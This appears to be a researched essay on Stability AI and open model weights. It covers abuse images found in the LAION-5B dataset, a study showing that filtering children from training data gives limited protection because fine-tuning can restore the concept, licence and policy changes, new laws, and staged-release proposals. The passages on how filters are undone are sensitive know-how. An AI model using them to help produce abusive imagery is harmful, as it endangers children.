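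Most of the abuse images Thiel found had scores above 0.9, so the strict threshold of version 2.0 would have excluded most of them. The looser threshold of version 2.1 would have let in any that scored between 0.9 and 0.98, but he did not say how many did.

It is much less certain how far these images made the models better at producing abuse material. The report, as quoted by 404 Media, said that they did not necessarily influence the output "drastically", because a model can combine the concepts of sexual activity and children without them. It said they probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of the same image were a particular concern because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim.

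Thorn likewise distinguishes two ways a model can become able to make such material. Its training data may include enough real examples, or the model may combine what it learned from adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn called version 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" partly because its training data allowed both. Removing the abuse images from LAION-5B would have dealt only with the first. It would still have been worth doing for the sake of the children in the pictures, because images of their abuse should not be used for training, whatever their effect on the output.

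### Replies and withdrawals

LAION took its datasets offline in "an abundance of caution". In its statement of 19 December, LAION (2023) said that the datasets contained only links to the public web, not images, and that it had developed its own "rigorous filters". The datasets did contain only links, but this was a weak defence because the links' only use in training was to download the images. The developers of Stable Diffusion also share the blame, because LAION's researchers had recommended the dataset only for academic research and had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

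Three months later, Stability AI defended itself to the NTIA by saying it had filtered the data for its own versions. The thresholds in the model cards support this, although the company had loosened the filter within weeks because users complained about picture quality.

Cleaning the dataset was harder than Thiel had expected. LAION kept its files in a system that records every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have created a public list of those links. He told Hendrix that the dataset needed a more drastic change, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children.

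LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had worked with Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, which supplied lists of links and image fingerprints. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reported that LAION removed 2,236 links. This figure counts entries that matched the partners' lists, so it may differ from Thiel's totals. LAION claimed only to have removed "known links to suspected CSAM", so images that nobody had yet identified could remain.

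Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, eight months after Thiel's report. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Two writers on AI policy, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had been preparing an article about the model, and Harris had contacted some of the organisations behind the model. Thorn thought this had probably prompted the removal but could not confirm it.

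Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering version 1.5, so that it would disappear from all but the "darkest corners of the internet", Fortune (2023) reported. But Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography, had followed Runway in removing it. The licence let anyone redistribute the model, and people had spent almost two years copying it and building on it. Old copies of the dataset were also still around. Thorn found what appeared to be one on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

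### Public data and public weights

Supporters of open release can fairly say that Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public. Thiel said so himself, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI's training data may also have contained abuse images, but nobody outside the company could check.

Thiel's discovery supports publishing training data, or at least letting outsiders audit it, more than it supports publishing weights. He needed the dataset for his search, not the model. The public weights made his discovery harder to act on, because nobody could recall the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people had already downloaded.

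Public data also took a long time to produce this benefit. The original model had been available for more than a year before anyone measured the problem, although there had been anecdotal reports of abuse images in the dataset. One reason for the delay is that hardly anyone may legally search for such images. This restriction limits the value of opening a dataset to inspection, and LAION should have involved the few organisations that could inspect it before publishing the links.

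Thiel similarly rejected the view that open models should not exist, and wanted more transparency about training data for all models. He also noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become safer in some respects, but that their developers disclosed less about their training. A company that publishes its training data risks embarrassing discoveries that more secretive competitors avoid.

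Even perfectly clean data would not have solved the problem, because offenders mostly preferred versions of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. Thorn thought that better filtering by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had filtered their own data as carefully.

### Testing whether filtering works

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 but kept images of children. Mostaque's other option was to remove the images of children instead, which Thorn and other child-safety groups recommend for datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow such recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test whether removing images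 of children would prevent a model from making abuse material.

The researchers could not ethically or legally make abuse images for the test, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They removed pictures of children from two public datasets, trained models on what remained, and asked human raters whether the models could still produce a child with glasses. If a model can combine "child" and "glasses" despite the filter, it may also be able to combine "child" with abusive content.

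The filtering was imperfect. The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images, and the best found 94 percent of the children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6 percent it missed could amount to millions of children.

The researchers measured protection by how many attempts a user would need to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 0.2, a user needs 11 attempts to have at least a 90 percent chance of success. A filter that halves *r* to 0.1 raises this to 22 attempts, which adds little protection when each attempt takes seconds.

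The models trained on filtered data needed more attempts, but never more than 12 for a high chance of success. The filter had a more substantial effect on apparent age, making the children in the pictures look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of this protection, and it could restore the missing concept even after a perfect filter. The researchers concluded that current methods offered "limited protection" to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The filter also harmed ordinary uses, making it harder, for example, to produce playgrounds, or young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother".

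An image of a child wearing glasses is only a rough substitute for abuse material, and the study did not test Stability AI's approach, which was to remove sexual images. However, Creţu and colleagues noted that other researchers had found the version 2 models could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

Some evidence also favours filtering. The review *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites research by O'Brien and colleagues, also from 2025, which found that filtering could make a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But that research concerned technical knowledge filtered from language models' training data, and such knowledge is probably harder to restore than the appearance of a child.

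Creţu and colleagues proposed that restoring the missing concept to an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. This standard is demanding because training the original Stable Diffusion took about a month on hundreds of processors, whereas fine-tuning takes less than an hour on a single processor that anyone can rent cheaply.

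## Stability AI after Mostaque's departure in 2024

Mostaque left Stability AI in March 2024, the same month the company sent its comments to the NTIA. His successors continued to publish model weights. They made commercial use cheaper for small businesses than it had been in his last months, but they also banned sexual content that the first Stable Diffusion licence had allowed.

### Mostaque's resignation and later views

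Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on 22 March 2024. Stability AI said he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", and he said it was "now time to ensure AI remains open and decentralised". According to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*, he also said his shares gave him too much power over the company and called for "more transparent and distributed governance in AI".

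*Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reported that investors had pressed Stability AI's management over its finances, that the company had explored a sale, and that the investment firm Coatue Management had called for Mostaque to step down. Senior staff had been leaving for months, and VentureBeat noted that top researchers had resigned earlier in the week of his departure. Decentralisation is unlikely to be the whole reason he left, since Coatue had asked him to go the year before. He may well have meant what he said about it, though, as he had objected to concentrated control of AI since 2022.

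Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, ran the company until June 2024, when Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive.

Mostaque went on to found an organisation called Intelligent Internet and to write *The Last Economy*, a book on the economics of AI. When he resigned, he still objected to a few people controlling the technology. In 2022 his remedy had been to let everyone download the weights. By 2024 he counted himself among those with too much control, and he wanted governance to be shared as well. This was an improvement on his earlier position, because somebody who downloads a model controls only that copy, while the developer still decides what to train next, whether to publish it and on what terms.

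### From OpenRAIL to a revenue limit

Stability AI started charging for commercial use of its main models in December 2023, while Mostaque still led the company. It introduced a membership scheme that kept personal and research use free. The Decoder reported that creatives and small firms would pay $20 a month if they had less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in funding and no more than a million active users. Larger businesses needed a separate agreement. Mostaque said the company would still publish the code and weights for anyone to access.

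His successors at first kept these terms. They offered Stable Diffusion 3 through Stability AI's hosted service before publishing any weights, and in May 2024 the company promised on its home page, *Activating humanity's potential through generative AI*, to improve the model further "in advance of its open release". On 12 June the company published the weights of one version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. People could download it for non-commercial research or pay at least $20 a month to use it commercially, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024).

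Users complained about the licence and the images. In July, Stability AI's *License Update* acknowledged that the terms had caused "some confusion and concern" and replaced them with a Community License, which lets anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue use the models commercially for free and generate unlimited images. The company also admitted quality problems, mainly with body poses and words that were too rare in the training data. It did not say whether filtering had contributed to these problems, as it had in version 2.0.

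In October 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 under the same licence, which allowed free commercial use below a revenue limit. The limit began under Mostaque, and his successors made commercial use below it free. These terms were better for small businesses than his membership scheme, but not as good as those of 2022, when the OpenRAIL licence let companies of any size use Stable Diffusion for free.

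Stability AI also has more power to end a licence than it had in 2022. The copyright grant in the OpenRAIL licence was irrevocable, whereas the company can revoke the Community License if a user breaks its terms. Stability AI's *Select a license* defends the power to revoke as necessary to "promote the safe use of our technology". Like the bans in the OpenRAIL licence, this power mainly affects businesses.

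The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the Community License. The Initiative's widely used definition of open source does not allow a developer to restrict who may use software or for what purpose. The bans in the OpenRAIL licence also conflict with that definition, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term for the company's models, both under Mostaque and after he left.

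### What people can download in 2026

By December 2026 Stability AI was presenting itself as an "enterprise-ready creative partner" for marketing, games and entertainment companies. It still let people download models, and its licence page listed Stable Diffusion 3.5, the faster image model SDXL Turbo, the 3D model Stable Fast 3D and Stable Audio 3.0, which generates music and sound effects.

Stable Audio 3.0, released in May 2026, is only partly open. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reported that the public can download three of its four versions, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters. The fourth, Large, has 2.7 billion and is the most advanced. Customers can use it through a hosted service or buy an enterprise licence to run it themselves. Stability AI had divided its audio models similarly in 2024. *Audio Generation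 Clear of Copyrights* reported that people could download Stable Audio Open, which made clips of up to 47 seconds, but could use Stable Audio 2.0, which made three-minute tracks, only through a hosted service.

Stability AI probably held back Large for commercial reasons. It said it had built the model for music platforms and other applications that generate audio quickly and in large volumes, and such customers can pay. An audio model poses far less risk of sexual abuse imagery than an image model, so if risk had been the company's main concern, it would have had more reason to withhold Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights anyone can download.

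### The child-safety principles of April 2024

In April 2024, the month after Mostaque resigned, Stability AI and other AI companies adopted child-safety principles drawn up by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in its training data, which resembles the rule Mostaque had stated in 2022. It also promised to test whether its models could produce CSAM, to release models in phases when their risks were unknown, and to publish an annual report from 2025.

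These promises are voluntary and bind only the company. Some still affect downloaded copies, because cleaner training data and safety fine-tuning change the weights before anyone downloads them. Others work only on the company's own computers. In July 2024, for instance, Stability AI joined the Internet Watch Foundation, whose hash list helps companies block known abuse images on their services.

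According to the first annual report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI compared "a subset" of its current training data with lists of known abuse images and found no matches. It also stress-tested every model for the ability to produce CSAM and found no problems. Because testers could not try to make illegal images, they used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity instead. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not get it to produce CSAM.

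These tests covered the company's unmodified models. Offenders have mostly preferred versions that hobbyists fine-tuned on pornography, and the company's summary of its report does not mention testing those.

The report also showed that Stability AI had not kept a promise to include provenance data, which identifies a picture as AI-generated, "by default in any image or video that our models output". A year after making the promise, the company attached this data to images from its hosted service but not to those from its openly released models. It said other kinds of watermark had reduced image quality.

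Stability AI sent 13 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children during the year. These came from monitoring its own services, so the small number is not evidence of how people used downloaded models. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. Thorn accepted the company's own report as fulfilling its promise of transparency, but Portnoff and Simpson (2025) stated in *Safety by Design* that Thorn had not audited any company's account.

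### The ban on sexual content

The largest change in the rules for users took effect on 31 July 2025. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits sexually explicit content, including any "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". It expressly covers people who run the weights on their own computers, which is where Mostaque had told users to make such content in 2022.

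The policy refers to the company's newer licences, so it probably does not apply to the first Stable Diffusion models, which people hold under the OpenRAIL licence. Under its stated penalty, Stability AI may suspend or end a user's access to its products and services. Losing access would hurt a paying customer, but someone who already has the weights can run the model without it.

The change to Stability AI's acceptable use policy had an immediate effect on at least one business, the model-sharing site Civitai. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), published on 29 July 2025, announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator the next day to comply. Civitai acknowledged that the change had caused frustration among its users.

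Stability AI's current safety page, *Stable Safety*, lists protections for open models and hosted services together. It repeats the 2023 argument that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". The filters it describes for training data, prompts and images also date from Mostaque's time. The table shows what each measure covers.

| Measure | Began | Whom it binds | Effect on a downloaded copy |
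|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Under Mostaque, 2022 | The company | Built into the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Filters on prompts and pictures | Under Mostaque, 2022 | Users of the hosted service | None |
| Child-safety principles | After him, April 2024 | The company | Only through changes made before release |
| Community License | After him, July 2024 | Users of the models it covers | A legal condition that the company can rarely check |
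| Ban on sexual content | After him, July 2025 | Users of the hosted service and of newer downloaded models | The same |

### New laws on abusive tools

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM.

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it creates an offence covering AI models "optimised to create CSAM", which had not been illegal in themselves. UKTN (2026), a technology news site, reported that the Act also bans nudification apps and requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June 2026 as the date the Act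 would take effect. But Dave (2026), writing for schools, cautioned that the government would bring in its provisions on different dates, so the offence concerning AI models may have started later.

The offence covers models "optimised" to create CSAM. A general image model like Stability AI's is not optimised for this, even if somebody could fine-tune it to produce such material. The offence is therefore aimed at people who make abusive versions, not at the developer of the original. It is a useful addition because investigators who find an abusive version on a suspect's computer no longer need to prove which images it produced.

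In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce CSAM, according to *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) by CARE, a Christian charity. CARE said developers could not do this themselves without risking criminal liability. Direct tests would give stronger evidence than Stability AI's tests with adult prompts, especially if testers also examined fine-tuned versions.

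### A more cautious case for open weights

Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, makes much the same case for openness as Mostaque did. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a language model that customers can download and adapt. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company did not claim Inkling was the strongest model available and had trained it partly on data generated by other open models.

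Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, argued that open weights let many people take part in AI development and let outsiders inspect a developer's choices. Unlike Mostaque in 2022, it started from the fact that release is "irreversible", and it concluded that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". It proposed assessing both the model and society's defences against misuse, then choosing the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

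For a risky model, the first stages of release could include monitored access to a hosted service, fine-tuning on the company's own computers, and early access for vetted people who work on defences. Hosted stages avoid the kind of leak that undermined the first stage of Stable Diffusion's release, because the weights never leave the company. The company also has time to discover misuse while it can still withdraw the model.

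Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, and had four outside organisations do the same. The company also fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This test of marginal risk depends heavily on what others have already released. If every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one available, a single careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Thinking Machines partly recognised the problem. It called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use. But Inkling was an easy case because its results were similar to those of other open models. For a stronger model, the company would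 have to rely on the second half of its policy and judge whether society's defences were ready before it published weights it could not take back.
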